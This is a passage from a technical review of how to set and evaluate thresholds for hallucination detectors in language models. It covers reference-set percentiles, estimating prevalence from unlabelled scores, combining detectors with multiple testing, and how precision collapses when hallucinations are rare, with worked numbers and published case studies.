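Most of these false alarms were on short documents, whereas the reference documents all had at least 500 words. On DetectRL-X documents of that length, the companion detector's FPR was 0.3%, compared with 13.6% on shorter ones. Length can't be the only cause, because both detectors flagged almost none of the short documents in several other collections. DetectRL-X may also be an unusual collection or include some mislabelled documents, since the latest version of Pangram flagged 3.3% of its human writing, against an average of 0.3% across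 the 19 collections. Whatever the cause, a user who relied on the average FPR would not have expected a rate of 13.6% for any kind of document.

### A reference set of good translations

The same group that studied hallucinations in 1.3 million translations later built a detector that uses a reference set of good translations (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022, *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*). They expected a translation detached from its source to have an abnormal pattern of attention. For each translation, they calculated the share of the model's attention that went to each source word, and then computed two scores.

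The first score compares these shares with an even spread. If four source words receive 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the attention, 45% of it would have to move to give each word 25%, so the score is 0.45. The second score compares the shares with those of good translations of similar length. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of attention that has to move multiplied by how far along the sentence it moves. The detector computes this distance for up to 1,000 good translations and averages the four smallest values.

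To find good translations, Guerreiro and colleagues took the 250,000 with the highest COMET scores from the data they had kept out of training. COMET is a learned metric that compares a translation with a human reference, so this step relies on human translations as well as the ratings used to train COMET. Filtering for quality made little difference to the second score, whose AUROC was 0.842 with the filtered reference set and 0.833 with translations of any quality. But AUROC only measures how well a score ranks translations, so these figures don't show how a threshold taken from an unfiltered set would behave.

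The inner of the combined detector's two thresholds is the 99.9th percentile of the first score among the 250,000 good translations. If a new translation's first score exceeds it, the detector outputs that score, rescaled to match the second; otherwise it outputs the second. Guerreiro and colleagues considered percentiles between the 98th and the 100th, in line with published hallucination rates. Those rates are a better guide for a percentile of all outputs, because a percentile of good outputs sets the FPR and has no direct link to how common hallucinations are. Of the four values they report, the 99.9th percentile had the highest AUROC on the annotated test data, so the headline result may be slightly too high.

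The outer threshold decides which translations to flag. To illustrate a fixed cut-off, the paper uses the 99th percentile of the combined score on 100,000 samples, described as coming from the "clean" held-out set. It is unclear from this description whether these translations were filtered for quality. If they were, the cut-off fixes the FPR at about 1% for translations of that quality. If they weren't, it fixes the flag rate at 1%, and hallucinations could make up a noticeable part of that 1%.

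They tested the detector on the 3,415 annotated translations that Guerreiro and colleagues collected for *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.8717, compared with 0.834 for length-normalised log-probability. At a threshold low enough to catch 90% of the hallucinations (about 265 of 294), the detector had an FPR of 47.56%, flagging about 1,480 of the other 3,121 translations. An FPR this high is typical at that AUROC. The invented detector, with an AUROC of 0.86, would have an FPR of 41% at the same TPR.

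The FPR on ordinary translations would probably be lower, because other detectors had already flagged most of the test translations as suspicious. The FPR also varied widely by type of hallucination. At a TPR of 90%, it was 3.56% for translations fully detached from the source, 41% for those with wrongful repetition and 65% for those only partly detached.

The model sometimes copied the German sentence instead of translating it. While copying, it attends to each source word in turn, as it does in a good translation, so a detector that tests for abnormal attention can miss these hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest catching them with a simple text comparison.

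### The Calibrated Entropy Score

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* applies the idea of a reference set to single tokens. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to all possible next tokens, and the entropy of these probabilities is high when the model is undecided. The researchers pool the entropies of all the tokens in good answers. They write F₀(x) for the share of these tokens with an entropy of x or less. The Calibrated Entropy Score of a new answer is:

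√(F₀(mean entropy) × F₀(maximum entropy))

If an answer's mean entropy is higher than 80% of the reference token entropies and its maximum is higher than 98% of them, the score is √(0.80 × 0.98), or 0.89.

Although the score runs from 0 to 1, it isn't a percentile of good answers, because longer answers have more chances to contain a high-entropy token. If the tokens are independent, the maximum in a good ten-token answer exceeds the 95th percentile of single tokens 40% of the time, so flagging scores above 0.95 would not give an FPR of 5%. The researchers' rule for setting the threshold needs labelled samples. A user without examples of hallucinations could instead score a set of good answers and use a percentile of those scores as the threshold, which would restore the rank guarantee.

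They also prove an upper limit on the FPR, on the assumption that the token entropies in a good answer are independent and come from one distribution:

FPR ≤ exp(−2 × m × g² / (ln d)²)

Here m is the number of tokens in the answer, d is the size of the model's vocabulary, and g is the distance between the mean entropy of good tokens and the level that sets the threshold. The limit shrinks exponentially but slowly as answers get longer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and g equal to 1, it is 83% for a ten-token answer, which is too high to be useful, and it falls below 5% only after about 160 tokens. The researchers' test answers had median lengths of 4 to 15 tokens. In a simulation with independent tokens, both error rates were 30% to 40% at around ten tokens and below 0.1% at 1,000. The researchers acknowledge that real tokens are not strictly independent.

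The reference tokens can come from answers that a judge has labelled as good or, in the unsupervised version, from all answers. To justify using all answers, the researchers prove that if the true reference curve is off by at most c, the share of hallucinated samples, then the estimated curve is off by at most c plus the sampling error. An error of 0.4 percentage points, as in the contaminated set of 10,000 outputs, is negligible in the middle of the distribution but is 40% of a 1% tail. The median hallucination rate in their experiments was 27%, so the bound would allow almost any error in a 5% tail.

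The researchers tested the score on ten models and eight question-answering datasets, usually with 500 answers for each model-dataset pair. The median AUROC was 0.653, and the versions with and without labels differed by less than 0.001. The result is modest, with a median gain of 0.007 over average entropy alone, but the score needs only one answer per question and did about as well overall as several methods that need ten. They used the same answers to build the reference curve and to measure the AUROC.

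In a separate test, they replaced up to half the reference tokens with tokens from hallucinated answers. The median AUROC moved from 0.6531 to 0.6533. They conclude that the score is robust to contamination, but this holds only for the ranking. F₀ always rises with entropy, whichever tokens it is estimated from, so contamination rescales the scores but leaves their order almost unchanged. The FPR at a fixed threshold could still change, and they did not measure it.

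### Combining several detectors

A user with several detectors might set each to an FPR of 5% and flag an output if any detector flags it. With five independent detectors, the combined FPR would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2026) describes a way to combine scores that keeps the combined FPR below a chosen limit.

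Their method judges questions, using 20 sampled answers to each. It computes K different scores, such as semantic entropy and the similarity of the answers' wording, and converts each into a p-value by ranking it against the scores of good questions. It then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the j-th with the limit

α × j / (K × (1 + ε) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K))

and flags the question if any p-value is at or below its limit. With four scores, α at 10% and ε at 0, the limits are 1.2%, 2.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. One very small p-value is enough for a flag, and so are two that are both fairly small. P-values of 2%, 2.2%, 30% and 50% would lead to a flag because the second is below 2.4%, even though the first is above 1.2%. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K keeps the FPR under control even when the scores are strongly related, as they are here.

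The term ε is a safety margin for the limited size of the reference set. With a large enough margin, the FPR stays below α for all but a small share δ of possible reference sets. This guarantee is stronger than the rank guarantee, which controls only the average FPR, but it requires much stricter limits. With four scores, 1,000 good questions and both α and δ at 10%, the formula requires ε to be about 1.7, which lowers the first limit from 1.2% to about 0.45%.

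The published experiments do not test this guarantee. In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) state that 1,000 good questions are too few for a strong theoretical guarantee, and that they chose the coefficient α / ((1 + ε) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)) "empirically" to meet the required false alarm rate of 10%. The measured false alarm rate was therefore 10% because of how they chose the coefficient, and the results show how many hallucinations the method catches at that rate.

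In the 2026 version, the method caught between 72% and 90% of hallucinations at an FPR of 10%, across four models and three question-answering datasets. It matched or beat every individual score in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The individual scores were much less consistent, and wording similarity caught no hallucinations in one combination, despite an AUROC of 0.86. Ties could explain this, because if more than 10% of good questions share the highest score, any cut-off that flags a question will push the FPR above 10%.

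Including poor scores can also make the combination less effective. On school mathematics problems, where several of the scores were no better than chance, the combination caught 18% and 44% of hallucinations for two models, while wording similarity alone caught 33% and 64%.

The definition of a good question probably makes detection easier. Li and colleagues count an answer as correct if its wording overlaps enough with a known answer, and a question as good if at least 18 of its 20 answers are correct. Every other question counts as a hallucination, even one with 17 correct answers. By this and a similar standard, between 48% and 88% of questions counted as hallucinations. Answers that all match the same known answer also resemble one another, and most of the scores measure that resemblance. When the researchers lowered the cutoff to 14 correct answers, the AUROC for one model fell from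 0.92 to 0.87.

They argue that the variety of the reference set mainly affects how many hallucinations the method catches, and that the false alarm guarantee still holds. The guarantee holds only if later good questions come from the same source as the reference set. To test a mixture of sources, they drew 3,000 good questions from two datasets combined, and the AUROC changed by less than 0.3 percentage points. But they again compared detection at a fixed FPR of 10%, so the test does not show how much the FPR would change if someone set the limits on one dataset and used them on the other.

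## How can a threshold be set when nobody knows how common hallucinations are?

To use a percentile rule, the user must choose a percentage, but the prevalence π that would help them choose is usually unknown. Some rules avoid the choice by setting the threshold from the shape of the score distribution. Others first estimate π from unlabelled outputs. If neither approach is reliable enough, someone can check a small sample of outputs by hand.

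### Mean plus k standard deviations

A common rule sets the threshold k standard deviations above the mean score, often with k = 3. At a prevalence of 1%, the invented detector's scores have a mean of 0.015 and a standard deviation of 1.011, so the threshold is 3.05. The detector then flags about 11 good outputs and 6 of the 100 hallucinations. With k = 2, the threshold drops to 2.04, and the detector flags about 206 good outputs and 30 hallucinations.

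The user still has to choose a number, but it is k instead of a percentage. The flag rate then depends on the shape of the distribution. About 0.13% of scores lie more than three standard deviations above the mean in a normal distribution, compared with 1.8% in an exponential one, and the share can be as high as 10% for other shapes. If a score has a maximum, the rule may flag nothing. For example, semantic entropy computed from 15 answers with base-10 logarithms can't exceed 1.18. If its mean is 0.4 and its standard deviation is 0.3, a threshold three standard deviations above the mean would be 1.3, which no score could reach.

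Estievenart and colleagues describe a version that takes the mean and standard deviation from normal examples only, which makes it an estimate of a percentile of good outputs. It measures distance from the mean in either direction, so it also flags unusually low scores. With the invented detector and k equal to 3, flagging low scores would double the false alarms from about 13 to 27 and catch almost no more hallucinations.

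Hallucinations in the scored data raise both the mean and the standard deviation of the scores, and so raise the threshold. Suppose a much better detector gives hallucinations a mean score of 10 instead of 1.5, and their prevalence is 10%. A threshold of 5 would separate the two classes almost perfectly. But the overall mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 3.16, so the rule sets the threshold at 10.5 and misses 69% of the hallucinations.

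The median-based version is less affected by extreme scores:

threshold = median + k × 1.4826 × MAD

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the scores from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation when the scores are normally distributed. For the better detector, this rule gives a threshold of 3.57, which catches essentially all the hallucinations and causes about two false alarms. For the original detector at 1% prevalence, it only lowers the threshold from 3.05 to 3.03.

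The median-based rule fails when many scores are tied. If the model's answers all agree on more than half the questions, the median semantic entropy and the MAD are both 0. The threshold is then 0, and the rule flags every question on which any answer differs.

An even simpler rule sets the threshold at the highest score in a set of unlabelled data. *DQS* tested this rule on simulated measurements from a car's powertrain. As the data grew from one day to 28, the detector improved, with its F1 at the best possible threshold rising from 0.20 to 0.68, but the rule's F1 fell from 0.16 to 0.04. A larger set is more likely to contain an extreme anomaly, which pushes the threshold too high.

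### Fitting the tail

Peaks over threshold is a method from extreme-value statistics, and *DQS* notes that it is widely used for time series. The user picks a fairly high starting level u and fits a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which scores exceed it. If m of n scores exceed u, the threshold for a flag rate of q is:

threshold = u + (β / ξ) × ((nq / m)^(−ξ) − 1)

Here β describes the size of the excesses, and ξ describes how slowly the tail shrinks. When ξ is 0, the tail is exponential, β is the average excess, and the formula becomes u + β × ln(m / nq).

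For the invented detector, 500 of 10,000 scores exceed 1.68, by 0.44 on average. With ξ fixed at 0 and a target flag rate of 0.1%, the threshold is 1.68 + 0.44 × ln 50, or 3.40. The true 99.9th percentile is 3.24, so this threshold would flag about 6 outputs in 10,000 instead of 10. It is too high because a normal tail falls off faster than an exponential one. Fitting ξ instead of fixing it at 0 would reduce the error.

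This method is useful for very small flag rates, because it uses 500 scores to place a threshold that only a few exceed. But the user still has to supply q. The method can be fitted to all outputs or only to good ones, depending on which percentile rule is used. Either way, it gives a smoother estimate of the percentile but doesn't show how common hallucinations are.

### Splitting the scores into two groups

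The least-squares split doesn't need k or q. It tries every cut and keeps the one with the smallest total squared distance between the scores and the mean of their side. For the scores 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0, cutting between 0.2 and 0.9 gives a total of 0.025, while cutting between 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.385.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) use this split to make training labels. They compute semantic entropy from ten answers to each training question, split the values into high and low, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the model's internal activations. For a new question, the probe needs only one answer, or even just the question, instead of several sampled answers.

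The cut here labels entropy values as high or low, rather than choosing which outputs to flag. The probe returns a probability and is evaluated by AUROC, so the exact position of the cut matters little. Labelling the upper half of the entropy values as high worked almost as well. Errors were also common in the tests, with models answering between 11.5% and 79% of questions incorrectly, depending on the model and dataset.

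As a flagging rule, the split fails when hallucinations are rare. The table shows where it cuts the invented detector's scores.

| Prevalence | Cut | Outputs flagged, of 10,000 | Hallucinations among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 4,955 | 93 of 100 | 1.9% |
| 10% | 0.21 | 4,650 | 901 of 1,000 | 19% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 5,000 | 3,867 of 5,000 | 77% |

The rule flags about half of all outputs at every prevalence. At 50% this is sensible, and the cut lies midway between the two means. At 1%, nearly all the variation is among the good outputs, so cutting them in half reduces the squared distances most, to a total of about 3,700. Sorting every output correctly would leave about 10,000, which is much worse by this criterion. At this prevalence, the hallucinations' mean would have to be about nine standard deviations above that of the good outputs before separating the classes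 gave the lower total.

This failure would not show up on a balanced test set. In some of their experiments on computer logs, Chen and colleagues test on 5,000 normal and 5,000 anomalous samples, although anomalies make up only about 1.5% to 7% of the original data. A least-squares split might look effective in such a test but then flag half of all samples when the detector is in use.

Two papers from 2026 reuse the idea. In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?*, McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026) had 12 models diagnose faults in a simulated espresso machine. They measured the entropy of each model's first guesses and used the least-squares split to label it high or low. Models took an average of 4.85 turns to find the fault when entropy was high and 2.46 when it was low, so the labels were informative. The share of high-entropy cases ranged from zero for three models to 76%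 for another.

The labels also depended on how McCabe and colleagues estimated entropy. The eight formulas they tried fell into two groups. Formulas in the same group produced identical high and low labels, but between the groups Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was only 0.447. Changing the entropy formula may therefore change which cases count as uncertain, even with the same splitting rule.

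*KA2L* (Yin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant to find questions that a model can't answer reliably and then train the model on them. Its formula labels each question 0 or 1 and minimises the squared difference between the label and the entropy. But any entropy above 0.5 is closer to 1 than to 0, so the formula as printed always puts the cut at 0.5. With ten answers per question, a question then counts as known only if at least nine answers agree, since an eight-to-two split has an entropy of just over 0.5 using natural logarithms, as the formula does. Yin and colleagues found that moving the cut by up to 0.2 changed their classifier's AUROC by about 0.03 at most. As with Kossen and colleagues' probes, this suggests that the cut used for training labels doesn't need to be precise, unlike a flagging threshold.

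### Why mixed scores do not reveal the prevalence

All these rules face the same obstacle. Let f(s) be the distribution of all scores, g(s) that of good outputs and h(s) that of hallucinations. Then:

f(s) = (1 − π) × g(s) + π × h(s)

Unlabelled outputs can be used to estimate only f, and many combinations of π, g and h produce the same f. In the invented example, 43 of the detector's 500 highest-scoring outputs are hallucinations, but a histogram of the scores would look the same if none or all of them were. Even unlimited unlabelled data would not show which combination is correct, because more data only makes the estimate of f more precise.

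Assuming a shape for each class's distribution can make the answer unique. If both are normal, for example, only one pair of curves fits the mixture exactly. But when hallucinations are rare, the mixture is hard to distinguish from a single normal distribution. At 1% prevalence, its skewness, a measure of lopsidedness, is 0.032, compared with 0 for a single normal distribution. A sample of 10,000 scores from a single normal distribution would have a skewness at least that large about one time in ten. And if the good scores are slightly lopsided, the fit will indicate hallucinations that don't exist.

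Knowing g, the distribution of good scores, is more useful. Good outputs can't account for more scores in any range than there are in total, so for every range:

1 − π ≤ share of all outputs in the range / share of good outputs in the range

Half of the invented detector's good outputs score below 0. If 4,957 of all 10,000 outputs score below 0, at most 4,957 / 0.5, or 9,914, can be good, so at least 86 must be hallucinations. This minimum is close to the true count of 100 because only about seven hallucinations score below 0.

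This gives an upper limit on the good share, and so a lower limit on π. It gives no upper limit on π, because hallucinations that score exactly like good outputs can't be told apart from them in the mixture. The lower limit is also fragile. The number of scores below 0 varies by about 50 from sample to sample, which changes the estimate by 100 hallucinations. Raising all the good scores by only 0.01 would change the estimate by about 80. A reference set from a slightly different source could therefore create most of the apparent hallucinations, or hide real ones.

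### Estimating the share with several detectors

Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2023), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, try to estimate π without labels by making stronger assumptions. The contamination factor is their term for the share of anomalies. Their method has four steps:

1. Ten different detectors score every example, so each example becomes a point with ten coordinates.
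2. A Bayesian mixture model divides the points into clusters, each with a normal distribution. The number of clusters is not fixed in advance.
3. The method ranks the clusters from most to least anomalous, preferring those with high scores and little spread. It assumes that each cluster is entirely normal or entirely anomalous, and that a cluster can be anomalous only if every higher-ranked one is.
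4. It estimates the probability that the first one, two, three or more clusters are anomalous, and combines these probabilities with the clusters' sizes.

The result is a probability distribution for π instead of a single number. To link a cluster's rank to its probability of being anomalous, the user must estimate how likely it is that the data contain no anomalies and how likely it is that anomalies make up more than 15% of the data. Perini and colleagues set both probabilities to 1% and cap the share of anomalies at 25%.

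Tests on 22 datasets, two of them from wind turbines, compared the method with 21 other rules. Some of these used standard deviations, medians or quartiles, and one used Otsu's method, which is the same as the least-squares split. The new method's estimates of π were off by 2.6 percentage points on average, compared with 3.3 for the next best rule. The new method ranked first on eight datasets.

The resulting flags improved less. By Perini and colleagues' measure, using the estimate instead of the true share lowered F1 by about 12% on average. The next best rule lowered it by 13% and the one after that by 28%. The 12% and 13% losses are hard to tell apart, since the losses had a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points across the tests. For each dataset, Perini and colleagues considered only the detectors that did best when given the true share, so the figures leave out losses due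 to poor ranking.

An average error of 2.6 points may be acceptable when 10% of outputs are hallucinations, but when the true share is 1%, the error is more than twice that share. Flagging 3.6% of outputs based on such an estimate would give a precision of at most 28%, even with a perfect detector. Perini and colleagues call the problem "seemingly ill-posed" and attribute their success to the assumptions built into the model. It is unknown whether those assumptions hold for hallucination scores, because none of the tests involved language models. Confident false answers are a particular concern, since they could fall into the same clusters as correct ones.

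### How HaloScope separates unlabelled outputs

Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, apply the same mixture equation to language models, but they don't estimate π. They take the model's internal activations for each unlabelled output, subtract the average, and find the few directions in which the outputs vary most. Each output's score is a weighted average of its squared positions along these directions:

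(1/k) × Σ σⱼ × (position along direction j)²

Here k is the number of directions, and σⱼ is larger for directions with more variation. The score is high for outputs far from the average, where Du and colleagues expect hallucinations to be. They label outputs that score above a threshold T as hallucinations and the rest as truthful, then train a small neural network on these guessed labels to score new outputs.

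Setting the cut still requires labels. Du and colleagues choose T, k and the layer of the model on a separate validation set of 100 questions with known answers. They label an answer truthful if its automatically measured similarity to the reference answer is high enough, so nobody has to judge the model's outputs by hand.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, HaloScope reached an AUROC of 0.786 with Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.810 for a classifier trained on true labels, so guessed labels can be good enough to train a useful detector. Du and colleagues report only AUROCs and set no threshold on the final scores, so their results don't test a flagging rule.

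The procedure would be harder to use when hallucinations are rare. At a prevalence of 1%, a validation set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no hallucinations, which would leave none to tune T on. So few hallucinations would also contribute little to the total variation unless they lay very far from the rest, so the directions of greatest variation might reflect something other than truth, such as the subject of the question.

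### Checking a small sample

A person can learn about the prevalence of hallucinations, π, by checking a random sample of outputs, without assuming anything about the scores. The chance of finding no hallucinations in n outputs is (1 − π)ⁿ, which is 4.9% for 300 outputs and a prevalence of 1%. Finding none in 300 therefore puts π below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, finding none in n outputs puts π below about 3/n at the same confidence, so showing that π is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs with no hallucinations among them.

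This limit helps in choosing a flag rate, because flagging 5% of outputs can't give a precision above 20% if π is below 1%. Even when a sample contains hallucinations, the estimate of π can be imprecise. Finding three hallucinations in 300 outputs gives an estimate of 1%, but is compatible with a prevalence anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

To learn about a particular threshold, the reviewer can sample separately above and below it and then weight each result by the number of outputs it represents. Suppose the invented detector flags its top 500 outputs, and the reviewer checks 200 of these and 200 of the other 9,500. A typical result is 17 hallucinations above the threshold and one below:

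- Above: 500 × 17/200 = 42.5 hallucinations
- Below: 9,500 × 1/200 = 47.5 hallucinations

This gives a prevalence of 0.9%, a precision of 8.5% and a recall of 42.5/90, or 47%. All three are close to the true values of 1%, 8.6% and 43%. Without the weights, the estimated prevalence would be 18/400, or 4.5%.

The precision estimate is fairly reliable, with a standard error of about two percentage points. The recall estimate depends on a single output. If the reviewer had found two hallucinations below the threshold, estimated recall would have been 31%, and if the reviewer had found none, 100%. Even with none found, up to 1.5% of the unflagged outputs could be hallucinations, in which case the true recall could be as low as 23%.

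If the only goal is to estimate π, splitting the 400 checks equally between flagged and unflagged outputs is slightly worse than checking 400 outputs at random. The standard error is about 53 hallucinations instead of 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from the large unflagged group, so most of the checks should go there. With 64 checks above the threshold and 336 below, the standard error falls to about 44.

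Labels can also be used to set the threshold directly. *DQS* compared ways of choosing which time series an expert should label, over five rounds in 28 days. With ten labels per round, the final F1 was between 0.35 and 0.60, depending on how the series were chosen, compared with 0.04 for the label-free rule. With only one label per round, choosing series that differed as much as possible from one another gave an F1 of 0.53, and choosing at random gave 0.16. When 30% of the labels in the ten-label test were wrong, the final F1 was between 0.21 and 0.55, still much better than with no labels. The scores varied widely between runs, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

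Estievenart and colleagues use labels to set two thresholds with a guarantee. They flag outputs above the higher threshold, accept those below the lower one, and send the rest to an expert. For each pair of thresholds, they test whether a chosen risk, such as the FPR, is below a limit, and they correct for testing many pairs. If no pair passes the test, every output goes to the expert.

When hallucinations are rare, guaranteeing a limit on false alarms takes much less labelling than guaranteeing a limit on misses. To show with 95% confidence that a single threshold catches more than half of hallucinations, you need at least five labelled hallucinations, all of them caught. At a prevalence of 1%, finding five takes about 500 random checks.

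### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Checking thousands of outputs by hand is slow, so a user may have a language model judge them instead. The judge makes mistakes of its own, and when hallucinations are rare its false alarms can outnumber its correct flags. If the judge's TPR and FPR are known, the user can correct for this by rearranging the formula for the flag rate:

π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

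Suppose the judge flags 3% of outputs, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%. Then π is 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1%, little more than a third of the flag rate. The next table shows how this estimate changes if the true FPR is slightly different.

| Judge's FPR | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2.2% |
| 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 3.0% | 0% |

An error of half a percentage point in the FPR changes the estimate by about half. An FPR above 3% gives a negative prevalence, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong. The TPR matters much less, since changing it from 80% to 100% only lowers the estimate from 1.3% to 1.0%.

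The FPR therefore has to be known precisely. If the judge flags 10 of 500 outputs known to be good, its FPR is 2% with a standard error of 0.6 points, and the corrected prevalence could be anything from 0% to about 2.5%. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 points takes about 4,900 good outputs. These outputs must also resemble the ones the judge will assess.

Having a person check some of the judge's flags is usually more efficient. In the example, the judge flags 300 of 10,000 outputs. A reviewer who checks 100 of these flags at random would find about 34 real hallucinations, which implies about 102 among the 300. Dividing by the TPR of 90% gives about 113 hallucinations in the 10,000 outputs, or a prevalence of 1.1%, with a standard error of under 0.2 percentage points. This calculation doesn't use the FPR. It still needs the TPR, but an error in the TPR has only a modest effect on the estimate.

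## How often is a flag right when hallucinations are rare?

The share of flags that are right is the detector's precision, or π × TPR divided by the flag rate. Writing out the flag rate in full gives Bayes' rule:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The same rule is easier to use in terms of odds:

correct flags / false alarms = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

The first ratio on the right is the number of hallucinations per good output before anyone uses the detector. The second is the factor by which a flag raises those odds. The invented detector's cut-off is 1.645, the 95th percentile of good outputs' scores. It has a TPR of 44% and an FPR of 5% there, so a flag multiplies the odds by about 8.8.

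| Prevalence | Hallucinations flagged, of 10,000 outputs | Good outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,212 | 250 | 90% |
| 10% | 442 | 450 | 50% |
| 1% | 44 | 495 | 8.2% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 500 | 0.9% |

When hallucinations are rare, precision is nearly proportional to prevalence, so a tenfold drop in π makes each flag about a tenth as likely to be right. For half the flags to be correct, TPR/FPR must be 99 at a prevalence of 1% and 999 at 0.1%. Because the TPR can't exceed 100%, the FPR must be no higher than about π. At a prevalence of 1%, an FPR of 5% is therefore about five times too high for this target, even if the detector catches every hallucination. The invented detector reaches 50% precision at that prevalence only with a cut-off of about 3.5, where it flags about two hallucinations and two good outputs in 10,000.

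### The same detector in three settings

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect outside language models. Their detector uses sudden moves in the price of S&P 500 futures (contracts on a US share index) to find the times of scheduled economic announcements. They ran it on three sets of dates and could check every detection against official records of the announcement times.

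| Dates searched | Share with a real announcement | Detections | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 126 | 0 | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month | 82% | 122 | 11 | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month | 10.5% | 596 | 487 | 18% |

Precision on the third set was 18%, whereas the average from the first two sets would have predicted about 95%. Bayes' rule, with an FPR of 36%, predicts 17.7%. That calculation uses the third set's TPR, which a user wouldn't know in advance, but the average TPR from the first two sets still gives about 20%.

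The Federal Reserve dates cannot be used to estimate the FPR, because every date had a real announcement and no false detection was possible. Likewise, a hallucination detector tested only on hallucinations would have a precision of 100%, however poor it was.

The 36% false positive rate came from a programming error. The detector was meant to flag two-minute price moves larger than ten standard deviations, but it used the standard deviation of one-second moves. Ten of those equal only about 0.9 standard deviations of a two-minute move, and random two-minute moves exceed that 36% of the time.

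Huang and colleagues then simulated 5,000 time windows at a time and compared this detector with a corrected one, which flagged moves larger than three standard deviations of two-minute moves and had an FPR of 0.27%. When 2% of the windows contained a real event, the faulty detector had a precision of 0.053 and the corrected one 0.882. By Bayes' rule, these precisions both imply a TPR of about 99%. Each detector would find about 99 of the 100 real events, but the faulty one would also raise about 1,770 false alarms and the corrected one about 13.

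Any hallucination threshold set as a number of standard deviations can lead to the same mistake. Scoring a few hundred good outputs and counting how many exceed the threshold would be enough to reveal an FPR of 36%.

### A test with 20 hallucinations

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on reviews of scientific papers. They count a claim in a review as a hallucination if the paper contradicts or doesn't support it. Two experts compared 1,161 real reviews from NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference, with the papers under review, and found hallucinations in 20 of them (1.7%). People wrote these reviews, so 1.7% is not an error rate for language models, but the detectors still had to find rare hallucinations in real text.

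The detectors were language models that judged each review. The researchers fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-7B, on reviews where a language model had inserted errors. They also tested both models without fine-tuning, along with GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Opus 4.7, using only instructions. The table omits Qwen2.5-7B, which found fewer hallucinations and raised more false alarms than Qwen3-32B, with and without fine-tuning.

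| Detector | Hallucinations found, of 20 | Good reviews flagged, of 1,141 | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 22.1% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 | 337 | 29.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 376 | 33.0% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 | 0.3% | 85% |

Qwen3-32B, also fine-tuned on reviews from another conference, had much higher precision on reviews from the same conference with inserted errors. Its precision was 87%, its recall 85% and its accuracy 86%. These figures imply that about half of those reviews contained errors and that its FPR was about 13%. With the same TPR and FPR, precision at a prevalence of 1.7% would be about 10%. On real reviews, recall rose to 100%, but a higher FPR reduced precision further, to 7.4%.

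The detector is still useful at a precision of 7.4%, because a person who read only the 272 reviews it flagged, instead of all 1,161, would find all 20 hallucinations while reading 77% fewer reviews. Lin and colleagues suggest using it as a first screen, with a person or a stronger model making the final decision. If Claude Opus 4.7 checked only the flagged reviews and classified them as before, it would find the same 17 hallucinations and raise at most three false alarms. This more expensive model would also have 77% fewer reviews to read.

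With only 20 hallucinations, the recall figures are imprecise. At 95% confidence, a detector that finds all 20 could have a true TPR as low as 83%, and one that finds 17 could have a true TPR anywhere from 62% to 97%. The two detectors disagreed on only three hallucinations. If each detector were equally likely to be the one that missed each of these, the same detector would miss all three one time in four. The test therefore doesn't establish that the fine-tuned detector misses fewer hallucinations.

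The difference in false alarms is much clearer, because the test had 1,141 good reviews. The 95% ranges for the FPR are about 20% to 25% for the fine-tuned detector and 0.05% to 0.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude's range is less than one percentage point wide, but it leaves precision uncertain because its upper end is about 16 times its lower end. With a TPR of 85% at this prevalence, precision would be about 65% if the FPR were 0.8% and 97% if it were 0.05%.

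In a separate check, Lin and colleagues ran their fine-tuned detector on 13,803 reviews from the same conference and had experts examine 200 consecutive flags. The experts confirmed 11, a precision of 5.5%, with a 95% range of about 3% to 10%. This is consistent with the 7.4% in the main test. Checking only flagged reviews took far less work than checking every review, but it can't measure recall. Some of the false alarms came from reviews that quoted an exaggerated, unsupported claim from the paper under review, which the reviewer hadn't invented.

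### How common hallucinations are now

Many of the error rates that developers publish come from deliberately difficult tests, so they may be too high to use as π in Bayes' rule. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (a report on a model's safety tests) from August, covers three such sets of prompts: one representing ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, one of conversations in which users had reported errors, and one of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI warns that the results "do not reflect production prevalence". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, uses only conversations in which users had reported errors, and OpenAI again warns that error rates in ordinary use should be much lower.

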